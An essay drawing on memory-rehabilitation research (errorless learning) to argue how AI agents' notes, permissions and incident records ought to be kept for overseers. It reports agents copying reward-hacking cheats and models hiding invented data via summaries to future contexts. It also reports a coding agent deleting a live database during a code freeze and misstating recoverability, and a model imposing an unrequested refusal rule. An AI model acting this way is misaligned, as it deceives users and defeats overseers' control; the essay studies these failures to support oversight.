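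For Sonnet 5, turning the prohibition into a requirement raised compliance by 54 points. For Opus 5, a stronger model, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never followed the rule in any wording. Each version of the rule was a single sentence about a harmless comment, so the results may not apply to deletions.

Conditional wording did worse than a plain requirement for all three models in the table. This contrasts with the benefit people get from if-then plans, although those plans also involve practice and memory that an agent doesn't need. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent can overlook a conditional rule because it must first decide whether the condition applies. A note meant to be found by search can still name its trigger, but a standing rule about the agent's own actions should probably say "before every delete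 command" rather than "if you delete something".

Whether to add a reason to a rule depends on the model. Doing so made no real difference to Opus 5, helped gpt-oss-120b and hurt Sonnet 5. *Decision Context* found that adding a reason never helped and sometimes lowered compliance, possibly because the model could use the reason to conclude that the rule didn't apply. It also found that agents applied earlier corrections 69% of the time when the original conversation was still in their context. Adding the lessons as direct orders raised this to 90%, although some of those lessons came from tool errors that no user had pointed out.

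A good check also tells the agent what to do if it can't meet the requirement. *AgentGuard* (2026) gives each of its rules for coding agents a trigger that the harness can observe, the evidence the agent needs, any exceptions, and a safe alternative. In this form, the rule about deleting could say, "Before every delete command, quote the user's message approving it. Without one, list the files and ask." The second sentence gives the agent a way to continue without deleting anything, which matters because Yang and colleagues' agents rarely stopped.

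The agent could still invent an approval, or quote one that covered different files. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) advises developers to prefer instructions whose results they can check in the files an agent changes. For a deletion, that check has to come before the command runs. The harness can search the user's messages in the log for the quoted words and block the command if it doesn't find them. Deciding whether the approval covers these files takes more judgement, so anything that can't be restored still needs an approval gate.

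## Keeping errors out of the record

An agent that acts on its notes will also act on the ones that are wrong. A note can be wrong from the start, go out of date, or lose an important detail when the agent rewrites it. People with amnesia have a similar problem, because a mistake they make once can come back later as if it were the right answer. Errorless learning aims to prevent this by keeping people from making mistakes while they learn. Agents also repeat mistakes stored in their memory, though perhaps for different reasons.

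### Guessing and being told

In 1994 Baddeley and Wilson taught words to people with amnesia, healthy young adults and healthy older adults. The learner saw the first letters of a word, such as "BR", and had to learn which word the experimenter meant. In the errorful condition, the learner guessed, usually wrongly, before hearing the answer. In the errorless condition, the experimenter said "BREAD" straight away. Everyone did several rounds of learning and testing in both conditions.

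Gopi and colleagues report that all three groups remembered more after errorless learning, and that the people with amnesia gained the most. In *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, Page, Wilson and colleagues report that all 16 people with amnesia did better without guessing. If each person had been equally likely to do better with either method, the chance of this result would have been (1/2)¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000.

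Page and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 23 people whose memory was severely or moderately impaired. Each person learned 12 words in each of two conditions, about a week apart. In the errorful condition, the experimenter said, for example, that he was thinking of a five-letter word beginning with "WA", and asked for three guesses. If the person guessed the word at once, he switched to a different answer so that everyone made at least one mistake. He then gave the answer, and the person wrote it down. In the errorless condition, he gave the answer immediately, and the person wrote it down. Both the severely and the moderately impaired groups remembered more of the words they had learned without guessing.

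### Why the mistake comes back

Baddeley and Wilson blamed priming, a form of implicit memory that amnesia spares. Once the person has said "WATER", the word comes to mind more easily the next time the cue is "WA". A healthy learner can usually remember that "WATER" was wrong, but someone with amnesia can't, so the mistake competes with the right answer.

Hunkin and colleagues argued in 1998 that errorless learning helps the explicit, or conscious, memory that patients still have. On this view, a patient may consciously remember several words that went with "WA" but not which one the experimenter approved.

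Their evidence came from words such as "ARTIST", which some patients learned after wrong guesses such as "ARCHES". To test implicit memory, they asked patients to complete the pattern "– – T – S –". Errorless learning made no difference on this test, but it helped when patients had to recall a word beginning with "AR". Page and colleagues point out that "ARCHES" doesn't fit the pattern, so the test couldn't detect interference from the mistake.

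In Page and colleagues' first experiment, the severely impaired people could recall nothing of a story after a delay, yet they still benefited from errorless learning. In a second experiment, with 20 people, the researchers included the patients' earlier mistakes in a recognition test. Patients could tell the words they had learned from new words, but they had trouble when their mistakes were among the choices. The severely impaired group also had almost no memory of which of two tasks a word had come from. Implicit memory alone therefore seems enough to produce the benefit of errorless learning, although explicit memory may add to it in people with milder impairments.

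On both accounts, an answer comes to mind without any information about where it came from or whether it was right. A written note can include that information. For example, a patient who crosses out a cancelled appointment can see later that it no longer applies. Such marks may give agents an advantage over patients, provided that the model uses them.

### What the later studies found

Wilson, Baddeley and colleagues (1994), in *Errorless learning in the rehabilitation of memory impaired people*, tried the method with five people who had severe memory problems, on more useful tasks including learning people's names and programming an electronic memory aid. Errorless learning was better in every case. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* describes one of these patients, who learned to enter information into the aid. According to the same paper, however,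 only four studies have tested the method in Korsakoff's syndrome, and their quality is mixed.

Errorless learning may also help people remember to do things. Gopi and colleagues cite research in which it worked better than errorful learning when memory-impaired people had to carry out a task after a particular event.

*Implicit learning in memory rehabilitation* (2003) pooled the studies of amnesic patients up to 2002 and found a large, statistically significant benefit from errorless learning. It found only a small, non-significant benefit from vanishing cues, a method in which the trainer shows the whole answer, removes one letter at a time as the learner succeeds, and puts a letter back if the learner gets stuck. Gopi and colleagues describe an early study in which vanishing cues helped patients learn computer terms, but other researchers couldn't reproduce the result.

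The evidence in dementia is weaker. *Errorless Learning in the Rehabilitation of Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2012) combined data from 110 people, most of whom had dementia, and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.89). Only three of the individual results were statistically significant, which is not surprising in such small studies. Roberts (2013) describes the same analysis in more detail in *The benefits of errorless learning in mild cognitive impairment*. The analysis counted only tests given soon after learning, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. Roberts also ran a word-learning experiment with 11 people who had mild cognitive impairment and found no significant advantage for errorless learning.

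Some researchers have applied the idea to people who struggle to organise everyday tasks. Goal management training teaches them to work through a task in steps, and *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* is the protocol for a trial of an errorless version. Trainers can give instructions before each step, demonstrate it or provide cue cards, so that the patient doesn't practise the wrong action. The reasoning is that each response to a situation, even a wrong one, strengthens the connection between the two. The protocol doesn't include results.

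### The case for retrieval practice

A common objection to errorless learning is that a patient who always hears the answer first gets little practice at recalling it. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again, partly because of the effort involved. Gopi and colleagues cite studies in which people with brain injuries remembered words and names better after practising recall than after studying them again. *Functional network activity during errorless and trial‐and‐error color‐name association learning* cites reports that trial-and-error learning lasts longer than errorless learning in young adults and people with early dementia.

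Patients can practise recall without making many mistakes. Spaced retrieval, which clinicians use in notebook training, keeps mistakes low by lengthening the interval only when the patient succeeds. Vanishing cues can also do this for people with milder impairments. Riley, Sotiriou and Jaspal (2004), in *Which is more effective in promoting implicit and explicit memory*, found that these people could do better with vanishing cues than with errorless learning, as long as recalling the answer took effort and usually succeeded. People with severe amnesia are more likely to fail and then forget the correction, so errorless learning is safer for them.

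The objection doesn't apply to an agent with fixed weights, because recalling a note doesn't make the model better at recalling it later. But keeping mistakes out of the agent's notes may deprive it of useful information about what has already failed.

### Agents that copy their own mistakes

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that reuse records of past tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about patients' health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind today's best models.

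Before each task, the harness gave the agent its records of the most similar past tasks, including what it had done in them. The more a new task resembled an old one, the more the agent's answer resembled the old answer. This helps if the old answer was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may copy the mistake, save it again and pass it on to a later task.

The table shows how often each agent succeeded with different rules for saving its work. All of them started with a small set of examples.

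| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only work that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for two of the agents and made almost no difference for the third. The strictest rule worked best for all three, but it relied on an answer key, which Xiong and colleagues used as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. A deployed agent rarely has an answer key. The language-model reviewer is more realistic, but it was still worse than saving nothing for the driving agent.

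Another test shows that the mistakes themselves hurt the agent's performance. The researchers gave the driving agent the same past cases but replaced its recorded answers with correct ones. It did better at once, and for the agent that saved everything, the advantage of having correct answers kept growing as it completed more tasks.

### Correct solutions that become bad lessons

An agent can spoil its memory by rewriting it, even when every record is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, showed it the correct solutions one at a time, and had it update a set of general lessons after each.

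After ten rounds of this, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the same 19 puzzles (52.6%) with the lessons in its context. The paper's abstract gives its failure rate as 54%, but the results show that this was roughly its success rate. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), which discusses the experiment, also reports 52.6% accuracy.

A small loss in each round would be enough to cause this. If each round spoils a fraction q of the solutions that still work, and none recover, the share left after ten rounds is

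(1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.526

which gives q ≈ 0.06. This is only a simple model of what happened, but it shows that an agent could lose nearly half of its puzzles even though 94% of its working solutions survived each round.

Luck probably doesn't explain the decline. The puzzles were ones the model had just solved, and some of those first successes may have been lucky, which could make its later results look worse than they are. But when GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. In a larger test with 33 puzzles, its average accuracy with memory also fell from 55.1% after one round of updates to 38.5% after ten.

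Zhang and colleagues let four newer models manage their own memory as they worked through 400 steps. These models did better at first but showed the same decline.

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

By the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher with memory than without it. These models are older than the strongest models of December 2026, so developers should repeat the test with the model they plan to use.

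To find which part of the updating caused the damage, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same solutions in the same order and varied only what it could do with its lessons.

| How the agent updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons | 43.2% |
| Added new lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Added or deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Added new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
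| Kept the original solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the single most damaging step. But stopping it added only 6.8 points when the agent could still see its old lessons, and also hiding those lessons added another 20. Much of the harm from bad lessons seems to come from their influence on later ones.

Some lessons were wrong because the model had merged puzzles that needed different methods, and others because it had dropped the condition that made them true. In a simulated shopping task, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and removing that procedure raised the agent's success rate.

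A dropped condition could also turn a limited permission into a general one. Suppose a user lets an agent delete some test files, and the agent records that the user is happy for it to delete files. That record could lead to a serious mistake. An agent should therefore never generalise from an approval, but store the user's exact words and what they covered.

### Lessons that recreate an error

Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. Wang and colleagues, in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a lesson can lead an agent to make a mistake that enters the record of its work, from which the agent may later draw the same lesson again. They found links between earlier and later lessons that fit this account but don't prove that one caused the other.

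Their remedy is to keep the records of past tasks and discard the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent finds similar past tasks and checks which way of using the records has worked best on them. It can read the records directly or draw up temporary advice from successes or failures. After the task, it discards the advice and saves only a record of what happened.

Wang and colleagues compared this design with seven others, using three open models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. It had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type. Agents that kept only records, without the temporary advice, did better than agents that kept only lessons in seven of the nine. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on the science tasks, for example, the success rates were 34.0% with lessons alone, 43.8% with records alone and 52.6% with the new design.

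This design suits know-how that an agent picks up from its own work. A user's standing rule is different because the agent didn't conclude it from experience and shouldn't have to work it out again each time.

### Copying a rejected cheat

One way to handle a bad record is to label it as bad. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested such labels in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

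Agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid next changed the label but kept the cheating code the same. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labeled as accepted, but most still copied it when it was labeled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer checked the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, then cheated.

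Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That is fair if the comparison is with agents who never saw a cheat, but 34% is also far below 94%. However, the two figures come from different experiments, and the reviewer may have discouraged cheating by making it less likely to succeed.

Other changes had very different effects.

| Change | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
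|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty, gpt-5.6-luna | 95% | 81% |
| The same note, gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| The same note, gpt-5.6-terra | 61% | 32% |
| An honest agent's note above its own code, saying it had stopped | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat | 64% | 21% |

The chat warning named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. It was much less effective once the cheat had been accepted in the record, when 82% of agents still cheated after reading the warning. A second warning helped in another experiment, where 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

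Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Developers therefore can't assume every model will respond to a bad example in the same way.

### Whether "this was wrong" helps

Vaid's results only partly resemble what happens to a patient who keeps repeating an old mistake. The patient gains nothing from guessing a word wrong, whereas the cheat let the agent pass a test that honest code failed. The agents could also read the label. Some may have copied the cheat because it worked, or because they took its acceptance as permission.

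*Feedback That Backfires* describes small models that tended to repeat a failed command after the harness quoted it. They are a closer match because repeating the command brought no such benefit. This suggests that a written mistake can prompt its own repetition, much as a spoken one does for a patient, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

Agents can nevertheless learn from records of failure. One system that Wang and colleagues tested, Reflexion, has the agent write down what went wrong and use the note in later attempts. It did better than an agent without memory in all nine combinations, although in one the difference was tiny. With Llama-4-Scout on the household tasks, the success rate rose from 29.3% to 46.7%.

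ExpeL, another of the systems, draws general rules from successes and failures. On the same tasks, it helped the two stronger models but cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate to 7.2%. Ouyang and colleagues' ReasoningBank also stores lessons from successful and failed attempts. Wang and colleagues' comparisons do not separate the effect of recording a failure from the effect of writing lessons in general.

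When Wang and colleagues' own design draws advice from failed attempts, it also searches for a successful attempt to pair with them, so the agent can see what to do as well as what to avoid.

An agent's everyday notes should state the correction as an instruction and leave out the mistake. For example, "Connect to the database through the read-only account" is safer than a copy of the command that wiped a table, followed by "don't do this". If the agent needs to know that something failed, the note can explain why and give the alternative without reproducing the command.

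A developer could test this by giving copies of the same agent a note containing only the right method, only the labelled mistake, or both. No published study seems to have made that comparison.

Clearing the context may help too. Vaid gave agents a second problem whose record was empty. Of the agents that had encountered an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem. When a new agent inherited the first agent's notes but not its conversation, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. After a serious mistake, a harness could restart the agent with corrected notes and save the old conversation for investigators.

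### Recording where a note came from

Page and colleagues studied patients who could recognise a word without knowing where they had seen it. An agent's note that contains only "Refunds over $500 are fine" has the same weakness, because it omits the source. The agent may have heard this from the user, read it on a web page, or inferred it from one case. Each of these sources deserves a different amount of trust.

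The harness should record the source of each note, because it knows whether the text came from a user, a tool or the model. A model that writes its own labels could get them wrong, just as it gets other details wrong. If the agent rewrites a note, the new version should count as the agent's inference and link to the original. Otherwise, the agent could give a guess the same authority as a user's instruction just because both appear in the same summary.

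Labeling a note lets the harness enforce simple rules, such as never treating an inference as an approval, but Vaid's experiments show that a label can't guarantee the model will give the note the right weight.

### Dates, expiry and deletion

A correct note can become wrong without anyone changing it. A note that the test server is down may be out of date by the afternoon, while a note about a food allergy will probably stay correct for years. Each note should therefore include the dates it was recorded and last confirmed. Notes about temporary conditions should also have an expiry date.

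Instead of deleting an expired note, the harness can tell the agent to check it before using it. For the test server, the agent could try to connect. No published experiment seems to have tested expiry dates on agents' notes, so this is only a design suggestion.

The nearest evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who tested ways of deleting old records. One was to remove a record if tasks that used it kept going badly. For a record that the agent has retrieved k times, the rule is

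delete if k > n and (Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₖ) / k ≤ β

where Φ is the score for each task in which the agent used the record, n is the number of uses needed before judging it, and β is the lowest acceptable average. With the answer key providing the scores, this raised accuracy on health records from 38.9% to 42.7% and on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a language model as the judge, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the judge sometimes removed good records.

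The researchers also tried deleting records that the agent had seldom retrieved recently. This cut the health-records store from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering accuracy. Deleting safety rules this way would be dangerous, because an agent may go a year without needing the rule about restoring a backup and then depend on it. Standing rules should stay until someone with the authority to withdraw them does so.

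### Keeping the original beside the summary

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both favour keeping the original records. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that could choose what to keep mostly kept the originals and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. When the researchers removed the originals and left only the lessons, accuracy fell to about the level without memory.

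An agent that works for months can't read all of its original records, so it will still need summaries, but each one should link to the records behind it. PRO-MEMORY already links its summaries to the original messages, and checking those messages improved its decisions. A link is more useful than a complete transcript in a separate file, which barely helped the agents that Salle and colleagues tested.

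The harness should protect original notes from editing. If a note is wrong, the agent can add a correction that replaces it in everyday use, while the old version stays in the archive with its date and source. Overseers can then find out what the agent believed when it made a decision, and the agent doesn't have to keep reading the mistake.

An agent that keeps its original records can also check its lessons against them. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that learns the rules of unfamiliar games. An earlier version kept its memory in prose and compressed 2,416 entries into 106. The later version writes the rules it has inferred as short programs and runs them against the history of the game. If a program predicts something that didn't happen, the rule needs revising.

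Some workplace notes can become programs, though many can't. An agent that believes a nightly job always finishes by 6 am could check this against the job's logs before relying on it. A note such as "the client prefers short emails" is harder to check, so the agent should keep a link to the message in which the client said so.

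## Promises and past incidents that overseers depend on

When people correct an agent, they usually assume the correction will still hold next week. A manager who tells an agent to stop giving refunds no longer checks every refund. A customer who accepts an agent's promise of a replacement stops asking about it, and an engineer who reports an accident expects the agent to be more careful next time. If the agent loses the record, these people may be worse off than if it had never agreed to anything, because they have stopped checking.

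Ward (2026), in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, describes a system that depends on this kind of trust. He designed his team of agents at work to call on him only when something important comes up. The agents share a store of documents, including past decisions, so that he doesn't have to repeat himself.

### What each record should contain

A permission lets the agent do something within limits. A promise commits it to doing something later or to not doing it. An incident record describes what went wrong and what should change. To use any of these, the agent and its overseers need to know who said it, what it covers, when it ends and which action it governs.

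| | Permission | Promise | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "You can delete files in the test folder until Friday" | "I'll stop offering discount codes" | The agent deleted a live database |
| Who said it | The person who gave it, with a link to the message | Who made it, and to whom | Who reported it, with a link to the log |
| Scope | The test folder only | Which customers, and whether it covers refunds | The systems affected, and others with the same weakness |
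| When it ends | Friday, or earlier if the person withdraws it | When the agent has kept it or the other person releases the agent | The precaution ends when someone confirms a fix, but the record stays |
| Action it governs | Each delete command | Each new discount code | Each command that changes live data |

The harness uses the last row to decide when to bring the record up. Without it, an incident report only describes what happened, and the agent has to work out for itself that the report matters now.

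If an agent asks by default, losing the record of a permission is usually harmless because it will ask again. Keeping the permission but losing its limits is dangerous, so the agent should treat an incomplete permission as no permission. It should still follow restrictions and keep promises even if the record of them is incomplete.

We can write the rule for permissions precisely. If a permission covers a set of actions A until time T, the agent may take action a at time t only if

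a ∈ A, t < T, and nobody has withdrawn the permission

If the agent rewrites the permission to cover a new set A′, then A′ must be a subset of A. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of property "scope non-expansion".

They also suggest asking whether anyone can revise a stored item and whether anyone can undo its effects. They surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on collecting and retrieving information than on controlling, repairing or removing it.

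### Project Vend's discounts

In 2025, Anthropic let an agent called Claudius, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, customers talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes. One employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius said this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

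Anthropic doesn't say whether Claudius wrote the plan in its notes or looked at them before offering the next code, so we can't tell whether this was forgetting, as it appears to be. Claudius may have failed to record the plan, or it may have recorded the plan but failed to check its notes.

Claudius may also have had the plan in its context and given in to the customers anyway. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges, but it also suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, a problem that better external memory wouldn't fix.

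Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius got better instructions, customer records, a tool for setting reminders, and a manager, another agent built on the same model. After Anthropic added the manager, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items.

The manager refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic concluded that the manager hadn't helped much and might have made things worse.

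Anthropic gives more credit to better prompts and to making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching a product before quoting a price. This doesn't reveal the original cause either, because an instruction in the prompt is always in the agent's context and so could help an agent that had forgotten its plan as well as one that was too eager to please.

The refunds show why the scope of a promise matters. Someone who checked only the discount codes would have seen a large improvement, even though the shop was giving up revenue in other ways. A better record would have covered any reduction in what customers pay. It should also have made clear whether Claudius was making a promise or announcing a plan, because a shopkeeper can change a plan without asking anyone.

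### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the production database anyway. By SaaStr's count, the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Some of the evidence suggests a memory failure. Lemkin complained in a post the next day that he couldn't stop the agent ignoring his freezes "for more than a chat or two" (reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*). We would expect this if the freeze existed only in a conversation and each new conversation started without it.

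The agent broke a freeze again two days later. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying it happened in their first talk of the day. The agent may have lost the freeze overnight if he had declared it the day before, but it must have ignored the freeze if he had just repeated it.

The deletion itself looks less like forgetting. When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, it admitted it had and cited his order that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Lemkin's question didn't contain those words, so the agent could probably still read the order.

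A report in the AI Incident Database quotes another admission: "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it." As in the PocketOS case, the confession can't show why the agent acted as it did. Most likely, the agent failed either to match the rule to the command or to act on the rule. To confirm this, an investigator would need to know what was in the agent's context when it ran the command. NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem.

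The agent should not have been able to reach live customer data, whatever it remembered. The app used a single database for both development and live customers, and the agent had direct access to it. Masad responded by starting to separate development and live databases automatically, which protects live data even from an agent that ignores its instructions. SaaStr says there was also no way to enforce a freeze, and doubts that the new planning-only mode would enforce one. To enforce a freeze, the platform itself would have to block every change until the user lifted the freeze.

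After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried, and it worked. SaaStr calls this deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the agent may have been guessing.

Lemkin says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr links these warnings to the freeze, while The Register quotes his remark after describing a database of fictional people that the agent had created. A timestamped log of his messages would show which action the warnings covered.

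### Records that failed in 2026

The OpenClaw inbox deletion is the clearest recent case of a lost instruction with serious consequences, although even there the explanation comes from the user. Two other first-hand accounts from 2026 describe records failing in different ways.

*The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a thriller that a user was playing out with Claude models in one chat of more than 6,000 messages. After a compaction on 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 had lost track of what had happened a few scenes earlier, and it guessed wrongly to fill one gap.

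Memory failed here because the record did not survive. After earlier compactions, the model had received a system note that a file contained the full conversation. This time the older transcript was gone, and the model had only a short summary and its own notes. The model wrote that its search for the older text in the chat returned only "content redacted". A safety filter had flagged the chat, but the app didn't warn the user.

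Nothing serious depended on the story, and the user could retell the missing events, but an overseer who didn't know what had happened couldn't fill in the gap. Software should therefore notify the user when older records become unavailable, and the agent should say that it doesn't know instead of guessing.

In Ward's case the record survived but was false. While reading an agent's reasoning, he noticed a line saying he had decided something should be done a certain way. He had not decided that, and he wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had written the claim into a document, and nobody could tell where it had come from. He says this has happened several times.

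The failure was in the first step, recording. Every later step worked as designed, so the next agent found the false decision, saw that it was relevant and began to follow it. Ward points out that his name made the mistake harder to catch, because agents question a decision less when they think a person made it. He noticed only because he happened to be reading at the time.

### Who should keep the record

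Researchers who study memory problems often prefer a relative's ratings to the patient's own. Patients who are poorly aware of their impairment underreport their lapses, and someone who forgets an appointment may also forget having missed it. This makes the perfect datebook scores of Kime and colleagues' patient hard to interpret, because they depend largely on her own entries.

Relatives can be wrong too. They don't see what happens while they are out, and a tired carer may notice failures more than successes. But their mistakes don't come from the memory problem that the researchers want to measure.

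The case for keeping an outside record of an agent's actions is similar, although the comparison is an inference. Agents can also misreport for reasons other than poor awareness. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes two reports that OpenAI published in September 2026 about its models' behaviour during reinforcement learning.

In one report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an agent preparing a financial model couldn't find the historical data it needed. In its compaction summary, it proposed inventing reasonable figures and not mentioning this unless the user asked. Another agent used sources that didn't match the versions it was recording, and left an instruction for the next context not to mention the mismatch. OpenAI says the model often followed such instructions after compaction. It explains that training can reward a model for hiding a failure, and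 that the summary lets the model keep hiding it after its context has been cleared.

OpenAI's monitors flagged 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries for this and, after improvements in alignment, 0.27% of GPT-6 Astra's. If each summary carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one such instruction in ten summaries would be

1 − (1 − 0.0215)¹⁰ ≈ 20%

for Sol and about 3% for Astra. The risks are probably not independent, and rates from training don't tell us how often deployed agents do this. Still, a rate that looks negligible for one summary can matter over a long job.

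In these cases, the agent's memory lost no facts. It preserved a plan to mislead the user, and better memory would have preserved that plan too.

An agent's notes can also describe things that never happened. On 1 April 2025, during a confused episode in which Claudius seemed to believe it was a person, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had not taken place. According to the notes, Claudius learned at the meeting that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

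The harness should therefore write the log that overseers rely on. Zhou and colleagues describe the harness as the place where developers constrain an agent and make its behaviour observable. The harness can record commands and approvals without the model's help, and the agent should not be able to edit or delete this log.

People also have to be able to read the log, and few overseers will go through thousands of lines of tool output after every incident. The agent can write a short account for them, as long as each important claim links to an entry in the log. Overseers can then treat any claim without a link as the agent's opinion. In Ward's case, the lack of a link to one of his messages would have shown that the decision might not be his.

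A log can show that an agent broke a rule it had in its context, but not whether it overlooked the rule or decided against it. The log is also incomplete if the agent can act outside the harness.

### How lasting memory can make oversight harder

One serious argument for letting agents forget is that it makes their behaviour easier to check. Ding and colleagues point out that when an agent starts afresh on each task, its designer can largely reason about one task at a time. If the instructions are sound and the tool calls are authorised, the agent should behave well. An agent with lasting memory may act on something it stored months ago, so checking today's instructions isn't enough.

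An agent with a poorly maintained memory can do worse than one with no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent with no memory scored 0.31, while an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, as did one that replaced old entries with the newest. The test reversed the facts completely, which is close to the hardest case for an agent that relies on its notes.

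An agent may also save an instruction that its user never gave. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents can store planted text as trusted fact if there are no checks on what they write to memory. The resulting behaviour can continue long after someone has deleted the original entry.

This can happen without anyone planting anything. In the second OpenAI report, an unreleased model added a rule to its own summary while working on a literature review: the answer had to be under 30 words, with no tools or citations. After compaction, the model obeyed the rule, replied with a 23-word refusal and got the task wrong. OpenAI found 27 summaries with suspicious instructions in that training run. The behaviour was rare and hard to reproduce, and in the other two examples the model didn't follow the instructions in the next context.

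Lasting memory can also expose private information. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that data can leak between users who share a store. A detailed incident record is particularly sensitive because it may contain customers' names, their messages and an account of someone's mistake.

An agent's behaviour can drift from what its developers tested as it accumulates notes. An evaluator may approve an agent while its memory is empty. Six months later, the agent has the same weights but hundreds of notes, some of which affect what it does. Another copy that has worked for a different team will have different notes and may behave differently. Overseers can then rely less on the model's approval to predict how either copy will behave.

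These are good reasons to restrict what agents remember, but an agent that forgets everything also forgets its restrictions. The reasons apply most strongly to the lessons and guesses that agents write for themselves, and much less to a short list of rules, promises and incidents that people have checked. Without that list, someone would have to repeat every correction at the start of every task, and would eventually leave something out.

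### Review, version history and limited write access

Developers can limit who writes what. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends checking the source and the writer's permissions before anything enters memory, instead of filtering entries out later. An agent could write its own working notes freely, but if it proposed a permission or a rule, the harness would store it only after a person had confirmed it. If people had to confirm every note, they would soon approve them without reading, but permissions and standing rules should be few enough to read properly.

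A harness can also let an agent condense old tool results while protecting the user's instructions. Franke (2026), in *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, tested one in which the agent chooses which results to replace with short notes and can recover the exact originals from an archive.

In one debugging job followed by an unrelated task, the agent's prompt ended at about 232,000 tokens, compared with 912,000 when the agent kept everything. The estimated cost fell from about $4.38 to between $1.28 and $1.44, though the work took 17% longer. Both versions passed the main test, and neither fully passed the follow-up. A different project produced no savings, and in an earlier trial the work was worse. These are single runs, but they show that saving space doesn't require giving the agent control over its rules.

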